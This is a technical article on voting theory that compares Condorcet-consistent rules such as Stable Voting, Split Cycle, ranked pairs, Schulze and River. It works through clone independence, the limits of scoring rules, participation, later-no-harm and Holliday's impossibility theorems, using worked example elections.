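The list begins with b against c, with a margin of 12, but d wins if c withdraws. Next is d against a, with a margin of 10, but b wins if a withdraws. The other four matches with positive margins fail in the same way. The first match to succeed is d against b, with a margin of −2, because d wins if b withdraws. Split Cycle does not count b's win over d as a defeat, since d has a path of strength 4 back to b. Stable Voting therefore elects d, as ranked pairs does.

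Döring and colleagues list as unknown whether Stable Voting is independent of clones, but the rule as Holliday and Pacuit define it is not when ties are possible. Suppose one voter ranks x > x' > y and another ranks y > x > x'. If x' withdraws, x and y tie. If x' runs, the first match is x against x', with a margin of 2. Since x is a winner without x', x wins alone, so the clone breaks the tie in favour of its own set. Holliday and Pacuit point out that a candidate outside the Smith set can similarly break a tie within it.

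The rule does pass if no margin is zero and the only equal margins are the clones' identical margins against each outsider. Compare such an election with a smaller one in which a single clone replaces the set, and assume that any such pair with fewer candidates has the same winner, counting the clones as one candidate. A match in which an outsider withdraws then succeeds in both elections or in neither, at the same margin. If one clone withdraws from the larger election, another is still running, so by assumption the winner is the same as in the smaller election. A match against a clone can therefore succeed only for the winner of the smaller election, or for another clone if a clone won it. The match that decided the smaller election also has a counterpart that succeeds in the larger one, so the two elections have the same winner. By induction, this holds for any number of candidates.

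Stable Voting violates monotonicity. Moving candidate a up a ballot moves some other candidate, b, down, which may do little for a but help c, if b is c's closest competitor in one of the smaller elections. In simulations with six candidates and up to 51 voters, Holliday and Pacuit found that changing one ballot caused such violations far less often under Stable Voting than under instant-runoff voting or Smith-AV.

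A simpler version omits the condition about defeats in step 3. Holliday and Pacuit conjectured that when no two margins are equal, this version would always elect a candidate whom Split Cycle leaves undefeated. The two versions would then have been equivalent, and officials could have explained the simpler one to voters. Random searches found no exception. In *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) proved the conjecture for up to five candidates by hand and for six with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver then found a counterexample with seven candidates.

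The repeated withdrawals take a lot of computing time. In 2021 Holliday and Pacuit's program could comfortably handle about 20 candidates in the Smith set. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) shows that finding the winner is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

### The five rules compared

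The table assumes that no margin is zero and that two margins are equal only because of clones.

| Rule | Condorcet criterion | Smith criterion | Monotonicity | Always narrows the field to one candidate or one clone set | Clone independence | Independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
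| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stable Voting | yes | yes | no | yes | yes, by the argument above | no |
| River | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Smith criterion requires the winner to come from the Smith set. River satisfies the most criteria in the table, but the table omits some on which Split Cycle does better, such as those about spoilers and about voters who stay at home. The table also doesn't cover which clone should win. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard that does, and most clone-independent rules, including River, fail it.

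According to Schulze, more than 200 organizations with over four million members in total were using his method in October 2026, including the Debian software project, and the Spanish city of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016. People have also run hundreds of elections with Stable Voting on the public website stablevoting.org.

### A uniqueness result for Split Cycle

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method share all the properties in Tideman's conjecture, so singling out either one would take a further condition. The closest result to the one Tideman wanted is about a different rule, Split Cycle. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, prove that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of axioms, most of which concern when one candidate defeats another.

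The first group consists of five standard axioms, such as anonymity and neutrality, and one called Coherent IIA. Coherent IIA weakens the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition that whether x defeats y may depend only on how voters rank those two candidates. It lets other candidates matter, but only through the cycles they create. Under any rule that satisfies all six axioms, x defeats y only if x also defeats y under Split Cycle.

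The second group has two axioms. Coherent Defeat requires a rule to count every win that is not part of a cycle as a defeat. Positive Involvement in Defeat is closely related to the idea that extra ballots ranking a candidate first should not harm that candidate. A rule that satisfies these two axioms recognizes at least the defeats that Split Cycle does, so a rule that satisfies both groups must recognize exactly the same defeats as Split Cycle.

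Unlike Tideman's conjecture, the theorem cannot include resolvability among its axioms, because Split Cycle does not satisfy it. Neither ranked pairs nor Schulze's method satisfies all of the axioms. Anyone who needs a single winner still has to choose among several rules, and the choice can affect who wins, as it does with b and d.

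## Why can rules based on points not satisfy both?

Scoring rules are much simpler than the margin-based rules in the previous section, some of which are hard to explain to voters. A scoring rule gives a candidate s₁ points for each first place, s₂ for each second place and so on, and elects the candidate with the most points. With three candidates, plurality uses the points 1, 0, 0, Borda uses 2, 1, 0, and veto, which counts only last places, uses 1, 1, 0. A rule that gives every position the same points always ties all the candidates and is called trivial in the theorems below. Every other scoring rule fails both criteria.

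### Points and the Condorcet winner

Seven voters are enough to defeat nearly all scoring rules for three candidates:

| Voters | Ranking | Points for x | Points for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x, y, z | 3s₁ | 3s₂ |
| 2 | y, z, x | 2s₃ | 2s₁ |
| 1 | y, x, z | s₂ | s₁ |
| 1 | z, x, y | s₂ | s₃ |
| **Total** | | **3s₁ + 2s₂ + 2s₃** | **3s₁ + 3s₂ + s₃** |

Candidate x beats both y and z by 4 votes to 3, so x is the Condorcet winner. But y's point total is s₂ − s₃ higher than x's, so y outscores x whenever second place is worth more points than third place.

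The points separating x and y on a ballot depend on how far apart the ballot ranks them, and therefore on where it ranks z, whereas the result of a head-to-head contest between x and y does not depend on z. Two of the three voters who prefer y to x rank z between y and x, which widens y's lead on those ballots.

Plurality needs separate treatment because it gives no points for second or third place. On these ballots, x and y tie with three first places each, but the Condorcet criterion requires x to win alone. Plurality does worse on the simplified Burlington ballots, where it elects r, who loses head-to-head to both other candidates by 63 to 37.

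One larger profile is a counterexample for plurality and the other rules. Suppose six voters rank the candidates xyz, three zxy, four yxz and four yzx. The Condorcet winner is x, which beats y by 9 to 8 and z by 10 to 7, but y's total exceeds x's by 2s₁ − s₂ − s₃. This difference is positive for every non-trivial rule that never gives a lower place more points than a higher one.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that no scoring rule meets the Condorcet criterion when there are three or more candidates. Their proof uses reinforcement, a property of scoring rules.

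### Points and clones

Clones split votes under plurality and push other candidates down the ballot under Borda. In an appendix to their paper on runoff rules, Freeman and colleagues use these two effects to prove that no non-trivial scoring rule is independent of clones.

Pushing down rules out most sets of points. Take six voters:

| Voters | Ranking | After a′ joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d | a, a′, c, b, d |
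| 1 | b, d, a, c | b, d, a, a′, c |
| 2 | c, d, a, b | c, d, a, a′, b |
| 2 | d, c, a, b | d, c, a, a′, b |

Before a′ joins, c and d hold each place equally often, so they tie under every scoring rule. Adding a′ moves c from second to third on the first ballot but leaves d second on the next. Under Borda, d now wins alone by 17 points to 16, so adding a clone of a makes c lose. Similar profiles show the same failure for any scoring rule that gives different points to two neighbouring positions in the middle of the ballot.

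The remaining rules give the same number of points to every place between first and last. For most of these, Freeman and colleagues rotate the ballots so that every candidate is first equally often and last equally often, which produces a tie. Cloning one candidate then splits its first and last places evenly between the two clones, so both end up with a different score from everyone else. The exception is a rule under which a first place and a last place cancel out. For this rule they use four ballots, two that rank *a* first and *b* second and two that rank *b* first and *a* second. Cloning *a* splits its first places, so *b* wins alone.

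### What if the order of the clones is known?

These proofs let voters rank the clones in whatever order makes the rule fail. In August 2026 Goto examined whether a scoring rule could be clone independent if that order were predictable. In his model, a fixed share *p* of the voters who share any given ranking put the original directly above the copy, and the others put it directly below. A rule passes if the choice among the original candidates stays the same.

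With at most three candidates, including the copy, some non-trivial rules pass for every *p*. For example, when *p* is at least one half, one of these decides between two candidates by majority and, with three candidates, gives 1, 1 − *p* and 0 points for first, second and third place. But if the rule must also handle four candidates and *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, only the trivial rule passes.

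The first step of the proof is to work out what the points must be. Suppose equal numbers of voters rank three candidates abc, bca and cab, so that all three tie, and a clone of candidate a then enters the election.

1. Candidate b now has first, third and fourth places in equal numbers, and c has first, second and fourth places. They still tie only if second and third place earn the same.
2. Candidate a is first, second, third or fourth in proportions that depend on *p*. It still ties with b and c only if the middle places earn (1 − *p*)s₁ + *p*s₄.
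3. Setting first place at 1 and last place at 0, the points must be 1, 1 − *p*, 1 − *p*, 0. The same argument with two candidates and a copy gives 1, 1 − *p*, 0.

If *p* is below one half, the original would score lower than its copy under these points, so the points have to reward last places instead. This case mirrors the first.

Now let half the voters rank the candidates xzy and the other half zxy. Under the points 1, 1 − *p*, 0, x and z tie ahead of y. When a copy of x joins, z keeps all its points because the middle places are still worth 1 − *p*. But a share 1 − *p* of the xzy voters now put x second instead of first, so x loses points and z wins alone. With *p* at one half and four voters, the points are proportional to 2, 1, 1, 0, and z has 6 while x and its copy have 5 each.

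When *p* = 1, the middle places must earn nothing, and plurality meets this condition. If every voter ranks the copy below the original, the copy never takes a first place, and nobody's total changes. Borda fails even here, as Goto's earlier five-voter example showed. But plurality's protection is weak, because votes split only when some voters prefer the newcomer. In the school election, for example, Charlotte's 11 supporters ranked her above Michelle.

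Goto's condition is more demanding than clone independence in one way, because the original itself must stay chosen and a win for the copy does not count. The two conditions coincide at *p* = ½, because the original and the copy then always have equal scores, so one is chosen exactly when the other is. A clone-independent scoring rule would therefore satisfy Goto's condition at *p* = ½. Although Goto does not draw this inference, his theorem thus gives a second proof that no non-trivial scoring rule is clone-independent once there can be four candidates.

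### Eliminating candidates by points

Instant-runoff voting also uses points, but recalculates them after each elimination. Other elimination rules use different points, such as Coombs's rule, which uses veto points. Baldwin's rule, like Nanson's, uses Borda points, but it removes only the lowest-scoring candidate each time.

Baldwin's rule meets the Condorcet criterion because a Condorcet winner never comes last in the Borda order. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) explains that the margin totals behind this order add up to zero across all the candidates, and that a Condorcet winner's total is positive and therefore always above average.

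Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, compare three ways of turning points into a ranking. Their results for the two criteria are:

| Method | Plurality points | Veto points | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everybody by total score | neither | neither | neither |
| Repeatedly take out the highest scorer and rank it next from the top | neither | neither | neither |
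| Repeatedly remove the lowest scorer and rank it next from the bottom | clone independence (instant-runoff) | neither (Coombs) | Condorcet (Baldwin) |

The theorem of Freeman and colleagues about the bottom row states that instant-runoff voting is the only rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike and satisfies the following conditions:

- Removing the last-placed candidate leaves the order of the others unchanged.
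- If two electorates both rank the same candidate last, so does the merged electorate.
- The rule is independent of clones.
- If all ballots are identical, their ranking is among the results.
- The rule does not tie on every profile.
- Enough copies of one electorate outweigh any other electorate in deciding who comes last.

The first two conditions and the last together force a rule to eliminate by points. Clone independence then requires all middle places to earn the same number of points, for the reason given above, and leaves four families of points. Three of them reward last places, so when all ballots are identical, they eliminate somebody else before the candidate everybody ranks last. This rules them out and leaves only instant-runoff voting.

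The theorem is about rules that return whole rankings, and its version of clone independence requires the order of all candidates outside the clone set to stay the same. Freeman and colleagues know of no other elimination rule that would pass if only the winner mattered, but they do not know whether one exists. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out an elimination rule that meets both criteria when choosing a winner.

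A second theorem in the same paper shows that Baldwin's rule is the only rule of this kind that always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The proof relies on John H. Smith's 1973 result that every scoring rule except Borda's can put a Condorcet winner last. But Baldwin's rule is not independent of clones. In Tideman's 48-voter election it removes w, v and z in turn and elects x, but if the clone z withdraws, it removes x first and elects y. It follows, though Freeman and colleagues do not say so, that no rule that eliminates by points meets both criteria, even if they are applied only to the winner.

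Allowing ties on ballots does not change this. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* shows that several elimination rules are independent of clones when voters may rank candidates equal. One gives a full point to every candidate in joint first place, and another gives each of them half a point. But both are the same as instant-runoff voting when nobody ranks candidates equal, so they also fail to elect the Condorcet winner on the Burlington ballots.

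### Eliminating candidates without points

The obstacle is the points, not the elimination. Freeman and colleagues describe a rule called nested runoff voting, which finds the least popular candidate in each round by, in effect, running an instant-runoff election on the reversed ballots. It repeatedly sets aside the candidate with the fewest last places until one remains. It then eliminates that candidate and starts again with all the others.

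The paper proves that nested runoff voting is independent of clones, but does not mention that the rule also meets the Condorcet criterion. The rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate who would win an instant-runoff count on reversed ballots. A Condorcet winner loses every head-to-head contest on those ballots, so it cannot win the last round of the count and is never eliminated. On the Burlington ballots, r has 63 of the 100 last places and is eliminated first, and d then beats p by 66 to 34.

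The price is monotonicity, as with the hybrids that combine the Smith set with instant-runoff voting. This example shows the failure:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | c, a, d, b |
| 7 | a, d, b, c |
| 5 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | a, b, c, d |

The inner count sets aside d, with three last places, and then a, with five. Of the remaining two, c is last on 15 ballots and b on eight, so c is eliminated, and a wins because it beats both b and d. If two of the five bcda voters move a above d, candidate a has the fewest last places and is set aside first, followed by c. This time b is eliminated, and c wins because it beats both a and d, so candidate a loses as a result of gaining support.

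### Merging two electorates

Scoring rules are appealing because they are simple and because they satisfy reinforcement. Reinforcement requires that if two districts vote on the same candidates and have at least one winner in common, the merged electorate elects exactly the winners they have in common. Scoring rules do so because the points from the two districts add up.

Conversely, Peyton Young proved in 1975 that every rule that satisfies reinforcement and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally is a scoring rule, possibly with further sets of points to break ties.

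An example with five voters shows that a rule based on points cannot meet the Condorcet criterion. Suppose one district casts the ballots abc, bca and cab, and another casts acb and cab. By symmetry, the first district must elect all three candidates in a tie. The second cannot elect only c, because exchanging a and c gives the same two ballots. Reinforcement then requires the merged electorate to elect whatever the second district elected. But c beats both a and b by 3 to 2 in the merged electorate, so the Condorcet criterion requires c to win alone.

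Young and Levenglick used 13 voters to prove that no Condorcet rule always satisfies reinforcement. Brandt and colleagues found with a SAT solver that eight voters are enough, even if a rule may favour some voters or candidates. Eight is the minimum, because some versions of minimax satisfy reinforcement with up to seven voters and three candidates.

A rule that chooses winners and satisfies reinforcement therefore cannot satisfy both criteria, because it fails the Condorcet criterion. It usually fails clone independence too. We can infer from Young's theorem and the appendix of Freeman and colleagues that a rule with reinforcement, equal treatment of voters and candidates, and no separate tie-breaking points fails both criteria unless it is trivial.

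Whether this counts against Condorcet rules is open to argument. These two districts have no tied votes:

| District | Ballots | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 abc, 6 bca, 3 cab | b over c by 10, a over b by 4, c over a by 2 |
| Second | 9 acb, 8 bac, 6 cba | a over c by 11, c over b by 7, b over a by 5 |
| Merged | all 39 | a over c by 9, b over c by 3, b over a by 1 |

Ranked pairs and the other four rules from the previous section elect a in each district, but b is the Condorcet winner of the merged electorate. A majority in each district preferred another candidate to a, which won only because its defeat was the smallest in the cycle, so its overall loss is less odd than it looks. The two cycles run in opposite directions, so merging the ballots cancels them and leaves b with no defeats.

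### Merging rankings

Reinforcement is easier to satisfy if a rule returns rankings instead of winners, because it then applies only when the two districts have a whole ranking in common. In the example above, Kemeny's rule returns abc in the first district and acb in the second, so this version of reinforcement does not constrain the merged result.

Young and Levenglick prove that reinforcement and Condorcet's principle are compatible for rules that choose rankings, and that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral one that satisfies both. Their version of the principle applies to the whole ranking. If a majority prefers x to y, no chosen ranking may put y directly above x. If x and y tie head to head and are adjacent in a chosen ranking, swapping them must give another chosen ranking.

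Kemeny's rule is not independent of clones, as the 48-voter election showed. It follows that no neutral rule for rankings combines reinforcement, this strong Condorcet condition and clone independence. Ranked pairs satisfies the strong condition, because a ranking with y directly above x would be dominated by the same ranking with the two swapped, so it must violate reinforcement even for rankings.

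The inference would not hold if the Condorcet condition required only that a Condorcet winner be ranked first. According to Boehmer and colleagues, every rule that eliminates candidates by points satisfies reinforcement for rankings. Baldwin's rule is one of these, and it ranks a Condorcet winner first, but it is not Kemeny's rule. Like Kemeny's rule, it fails clone independence, but Young and Levenglick's theorem does not exclude some other rule that satisfies reinforcement, clone independence and this weaker Condorcet condition.

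## What else must a rule give up to satisfy both?

The Condorcet criterion alone rules out reinforcement, whether or not a rule is independent of clones. It also rules out participation, which guarantees that voters never get a worse result by voting than by staying home, and later-no-harm, which guarantees that ranking additional candidates never hurts the ones a voter ranked higher. A rule must give up other properties only when it has to meet several requirements together, usually including that it choose a single winner.

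### Voters who would do better to stay at home

A rule satisfies participation if casting a sincere ballot never gives a voter a worse result than not voting. Scoring rules satisfy it, because a ballot that ranks x above y never gives y more points than x. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that no rule that always elects exactly one candidate satisfies both participation and the Condorcet criterion when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. With three candidates, minimax satisfies both if a fixed order of the candidates breaks its ties.

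Participation requires that no voter can get a better result by abstaining. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed by computer search that, with four candidates, the Condorcet criterion and participation first conflict at 12 voters. For up to 11 voters, the search produced a rule that satisfies both. The rule is a list that names a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible margin tables. The listed winner always belongs to the Smith set and is a minimax winner in 99.8 percent of the tables.

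The proof relies on an objection to some winners. Suppose x wins although y beats x by more than k, where k is the largest margin by which any candidate beats y. Suppose k + 1 more voters then turn out, all ranking x first and y second. Under participation x must still win, or these voters would have lost their favourite by turning out. But y now beats everybody. The new voters turn each of y's defeats into a win, and y still beats x because its original lead was at least k + 2. The lead could not have been k + 1, because the margins in an election without tied rankings are either all odd or all even. The Condorcet criterion therefore requires y to win, so x could not have won in the first place. Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, calls a candidate who escapes this objection "defensible".

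Brandt, Geist and Peters start with ten voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |

Suppose that a or b wins. (If c or d wins, swap a with d and b with c throughout, which leaves the ballots unchanged.) Two voters with the ranking abcd then join. The winner must still be a or b, since otherwise one of the two would have done better to stay at home. Among these 12 voters, neither can win:

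- Candidate c beats a by 4, and nobody beats c by more than 2. Adding three acbd voters makes c the Condorcet winner.
- Candidate a beats b by 6, and nobody beats a by more than 4. Adding five bacd voters makes a the Condorcet winner.

This version needs up to 17 voters. Brandt and colleagues reduce the number to 12 by letting voters leave as well as join. If a voter's last choice is winning, the result must stay the same when that voter leaves, because otherwise the voter would have got a better result by not voting. For example, if a wins among the 12 voters, two bdca voters can leave, and adding one acdb voter then makes c the Condorcet winner.

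Allowing ties only slightly raises the number of voters for which a Condorcet rule can satisfy participation. With four candidates, the limit is 16 voters if they judge a tied result by the best candidate in it, and 13 if they judge it by the worst.

Holliday and Pacuit think that participation asks too much. A ballot that ranks x above y also affects the contests of x and y with other candidates, and those may matter more. The following margins show the kind of election they have in mind, before and after two voters with the ranking cbda join:

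| Before | After |
|---|---|
| d over c by 5 | b over a by 5 |
| b over a by 3 | d over c by 3 |
| a over d by 3 | c over b by 3 |
| c over b by 1 | a over d by 1 |
| a over c by 1 | c over a by 1 |
| d over b by 1 | b over d by 1 |

Ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Split Cycle, Stable Voting and River all elect b before the two voters join and d afterwards, although both newcomers prefer b to d. Swapping a with c and b with d turns the first election's margins into the second's, so any rule that depends only on margins and treats candidates alike must switch from b to d if it elected b at first. The newcomers made c's win over b larger and a's win over d smaller, which changes the winner. Holliday and Pacuit accept that the two voters have a reason to abstain, but every reasonable rule rewards some kind of strategic behaviour.

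### Later choices that harm earlier ones

Many elections let voters leave candidates off their ballots. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, introduced later-no-harm for this setting, which requires that adding another candidate at the bottom of a ballot never hurt the candidates already listed. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, showed that the Condorcet criterion conflicts with many properties of this kind, including later-no-harm.

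Under any rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, naming a second choice can make a voter's first choice lose. Suppose nine voters are choosing among a, b and c. One lists a then b, one lists b then c, and one lists c then a. For each candidate, two more voters list only that candidate. Unlisted candidates count as tied for last place, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 3. The rule must choose at least one winner, so suppose a is among the winners. If the two voters who listed only a now add c as their second choice, c beats b by 5 to 4 and still beats a by 4 to 3. The Condorcet criterion then requires c to win alone, so a loses. If b or c was among the original winners instead, the same argument works with the letters rotated.

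Instant-runoff voting satisfies later-no-harm because it does not count a ballot's later choice until every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated. The rule is also independent of clones, so of the two criteria, only the Condorcet criterion conflicts with later-no-harm.

Some people prefer instant-runoff voting for this reason. Hugh Warren, a member of the Electoral Reform Society's council, considers it a principle of preferential voting that a later preference should neither help nor harm an earlier one. His example has 99 voters and a cycle in which each candidate wins one contest by 50 to 49. If A wins, one voter can make B the Condorcet winner by changing the ballot AC to AB. A Condorcet rule therefore sometimes gives a campaign a reason to tell its supporters to list only one name, whereas under instant-runoff voting ranking other candidates cannot hurt a voter's favourite. If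 many voters followed such advice, the ballots would contain much less information about head-to-head contests, which the Condorcet criterion depends on.

One reply is that later choices can never hurt a Condorcet winner. Adding c below a on a ballot leaves all of a's margins unchanged, so a still beats everybody. The harm can occur only when there is no Condorcet winner, which seems to be rare in real elections. However, voters don't know whether there will be one when they vote.

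The other reply is that instant-runoff voting protects voters' first choices from their later ones, but doesn't make a sincere first choice safe. In the simplified Burlington election, the 37 voters who ranked r first and d second got p, their last choice. If five of them had moved d to the top, the count would have eliminated r first and d would have won. A Condorcet rule elects d on the sincere ballots. Both kinds of rule therefore sometimes hurt sincere voters, a Condorcet rule when they list too many candidates and instant-runoff voting when they put a weak favourite first.

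### First places that backfire

Participation covers every pair of candidates on a new voter's ballot. Two weaker properties cover only its top or bottom:

- Positive involvement: if x is a winner, adding a voter who ranks x first cannot make x lose.
- Negative involvement: if x is not a winner, adding a voter who ranks x last cannot make x win.

Holliday and Pacuit take these two properties much more seriously than participation. Ranking a candidate first is unequivocal support, so a rule is defective if adding such a ballot can make a winning candidate lose, even if nobody would ever abstain for strategic reasons. Both properties are compatible with the Condorcet criterion, since minimax satisfies all three.

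Instant-runoff voting satisfies positive but not negative involvement. Suppose two voters rank the candidates abc, three bca and four cab. The count eliminates a, and b beats c by 5 to 4. If two more abc voters turn out, the count eliminates b instead and c beats a by 7 to 4, so adding two voters who rank c last makes c win.

Ranked pairs fails both. In the following election a wins, and then two voters join who rank the candidates adcb:

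| Win | Margin before | Decision | Margin after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 12 | accept | 14 | accept |
| c over b | 10 | accept | 12 | accept |
| b over d | 8 | accept | 6 | skip |
| d over c | 6 | skip | 8 | accept |
| d over a | 4 | skip | 2 | accept |
| a over c | 2 | accept | 4 | accept |

Before the two voters join, ranked pairs elects a. It skips d's win over a because it has already accepted a's win over b and b's win over d. The two new voters rank a first, but their ballots also make d's win over c stronger than b's win over d. Ranked pairs then skips b's win over d, so it accepts d's win over a and elects d instead of a.

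Schulze's method still elects a here, but it fails in a different election. Suppose a beats b by 14, b beats c by 12, c beats a by 10, b beats d by 6, d beats c by 4 and a beats d by 2. The strongest path from a to d runs through b and has strength 6. The strongest path from d to a runs through c and has strength 4, so a ranks above d and wins. If two voters who rank the candidates a, d, b, c join, b's win over d falls to 4 and d's win over c rises to 6. The strongest path from d to a then has strength 6 and the strongest path from a to d has strength 4, so d wins.

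Both rules also fail negative involvement. In either election, suppose that two more voters turn out after the newcomers, with exactly the opposite rankings. They rank a last, but their ballots cancel the newcomers' ballots, so the margins return to what they were and a wins again. The same argument applies to every rule that depends only on margins, so any such rule that fails positive involvement also fails negative involvement.

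Split Cycle satisfies both. A candidate y defeats x only if y beats x and x has no path back to y that is at least as strong. A new ballot with x at the top reduces y's margin over x by 1 and weakens x's path back by at most 1, so a path that was strong enough before still is. A new ballot with x at the bottom adds 1 to the margin of any y who defeats x and at most 1 to the strength of x's paths, so x stays defeated. In both elections above, a keeps winning under Split Cycle. In the first, the rule elects a and c before the new voters join, and a and d afterwards. In the second, it elects a alone before they join, and a and d afterwards.

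### Holliday's theorems

Holliday proved in 2024 that no rule satisfies all of the following conditions:

- positive involvement;
- the Condorcet criterion;
- the Condorcet loser criterion, which forbids electing a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head;
- resolvability, for which it is enough here that some single ballot can break any tie;
- ordinal margin invariance, under which the result depends only on who beats whom and on the order of the margins by size.

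Each familiar rule gives up at least one:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Stable Voting | positive involvement |
| Minimax | Condorcet loser criterion |
| Split Cycle | resolvability |
| Borda | Condorcet criterion, ordinal margin invariance |
| Black | positive involvement, ordinal margin invariance |

The proof needs only four candidates. Resolvability and ordinal margin invariance together require a single winner whenever all margins differ. Tripling every ballot keeps the margins in the same order but moves them so far apart that one more ballot cannot reorder them. If there were a tie, no added ballot could break it, which would violate resolvability.

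Suppose c beats b by 17, a beats c by 15, b beats a by 13, b beats d by 11, d beats c by 3 and d beats a by 1. Only a and d are defensible, so one of them must win. If d wins, it must still win after three voters who rank the candidates d, b, a, c join. But Holliday constructs another election in which d loses to everybody and only b and d are defensible, so b must win. It must still win after voters who rank it first join that election. The margins are then in the same order as in the original election with its three added voters, so b must win there too, which contradicts d being the only winner. If a wins the original election instead, a similar pair of elections leads to a contradiction between a and d.

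Ordinal margin invariance is the least compelling of the five conditions, and Holliday had left open whether a rule could satisfy the other four. In *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, Holliday (2026) proved that none can. At the suggestion of the computer scientist Dominik Peters, he also replaced the Condorcet loser criterion with clone independence and proved that no rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, clone independence, positive involvement and resolvability together. Any three of these are compatible. Ranked pairs (with a suitable tie-breaker) and Schulze's method fail only positive involvement, Split Cycle fails only resolvability, minimax fails only clone independence, and instant-runoff voting fails only the Condorcet criterion.

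The proof uses clone independence in its first step. In an election with 209 voters, a, b, c and e are clones, and each beats d by a single vote. Candidate c beats b by 85, e beats c by 83, a beats e by 81 and b beats a by 79. This rules out b, c and e as indefensible winners, because each loses to a candidate with a smaller worst defeat. Only a and d remain. If b withdraws, a is the Condorcet winner, so clone independence rules out d when b runs. The winner must therefore be a.

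From there Holliday alternately adds voters who rank the current winner first and removes voters who rank d first. Under positive involvement, the added voters cannot make the current winner lose, and removing d's supporters cannot make d win. Where needed, resolvability lets one added ballot make a tied winner the sole winner. At the end, d is the only defensible candidate but cannot win.

The theorem still holds if resolvability is weakened to allow up to ten extra ballots to break a tie, or any other fixed number, because Holliday can replace every voter in the proof with that many copies. The version with the Condorcet loser criterion also holds if the rule only has to elect a single candidate when all margins differ. River meets this weaker condition and always elects a member of the Smith set, so it must fail positive involvement, although Holliday does not discuss River.

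### Spoilers who are not clones

Under a clone-independent rule, a losing candidate who is not a clone can still change the winner. In the Burlington example, instant-runoff voting would have elected d if r had not run, but it elected p with r in the race. No other candidate was a clone of r, and most voters preferred d to r.

Holliday and Pacuit propose two criteria that cover such cases:

- Stability for winners: if a would win without b, and a beats b head to head, then a still wins when b runs.
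- Immunity to spoilers: under the same conditions, b's entry must not lead to a result in which neither a nor b wins.

The condition that a beats b is essential. Suppose b beats a, c beats b by a larger margin, and a beats c by one vote. Most Condorcet rules elect c, but a would win if b withdrew. Holliday and Pacuit do not regard b as a spoiler, because the majority for b over a is a good reason not to elect a. A stricter criterion that ignored such majorities would face the problem that cycles cause for every majority rule.

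Stability for winners implies immunity to spoilers, and ranked pairs and Schulze's method satisfy neither. In the earlier 13-ballot election, every voter ranks b above a, but under ranked pairs b wins if a doesn't run and d wins if a does. For Schulze's method, Holliday and Pacuit describe an election in which a, b and c tie until e enters. Then d wins alone, even though both a and b beat e. Immunity to spoilers also doesn't imply clone independence, because minimax is immune to spoilers but can violate clone independence when there are three clones.

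Split Cycle satisfies stability for winners. When b enters, the existing majorities against a stay the same, and b does not beat a. Adding b can only create more cycles, so Split Cycle may discard more wins but never restores one. Therefore, if no candidate defeated a before b entered, none does afterward.

### Stable winners or a single winner

Split Cycle satisfies stability for winners only because it sometimes elects several candidates. Consider these wins among four candidates:

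| Margin | Win | Ranked pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | d over c | accept | keep |
| 10 | c over b | accept | keep |
| 8 | a over c | accept | keep |
| 6 | d over b | accept | keep |
| 4 | b over a | skip | discard |
| 2 | a over d | accept | discard |

Without c, the other three candidates form a cycle in which d has the smallest defeat, so d wins. Since d beats c, stability for winners requires d to win when c runs too. Without d, the other three form a cycle in which a has the smallest defeat, so a wins. Since a beats d, a must also win when d runs. Any rule that resolves three-candidate cycles this way, as all five rules do, can therefore satisfy the criterion only by electing both a and d. If every margin were a thousand times larger, no single ballot could break the tie.

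Split Cycle elects both a and d. Schulze's method, River and Stable Voting elect d, so a loses because of d's entry. Ranked pairs elects a, so d loses because of c, whom d beats by 12.

The table also shows why Split Cycle returns several winners more often than ranked pairs does. In the cycle where a beats c, c beats b and b beats a, the smallest win is b's over a. In the cycle where a beats d, d beats b and b beats a, the smallest win is a's over d. Split Cycle discards both of these wins, so nobody defeats a or d. Ranked pairs considers the wins one at a time. It has already skipped b's win over a when it reaches a's win over d, so it accepts a's win over d, which no longer completes a cycle. If all margins differ, ranked pairs produces a single ranking and therefore a single winner.

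Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, proved that the conflict does not depend on how a rule resolves three-way cycles. They start from expansion consistency, a principle of individual choice studied by the economist Amartya Sen, which requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from the combined menu. The binary version applies this to elections in which one of the menus contains only two candidates. For any rule that follows the majority in two-candidate contests, the binary version is equivalent to stability for winners.

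An impossibility theorem shows that no rule can treat voters alike, treat candidates alike, satisfy binary expansion consistency and elect a single candidate whenever all margins differ. The conflict arises with four candidates, whereas ranked pairs, Schulze's method, minimax and Split Cycle all meet these conditions with three. Neither the Condorcet criterion nor clone independence is among the assumptions, so abandoning either would not remove the conflict.

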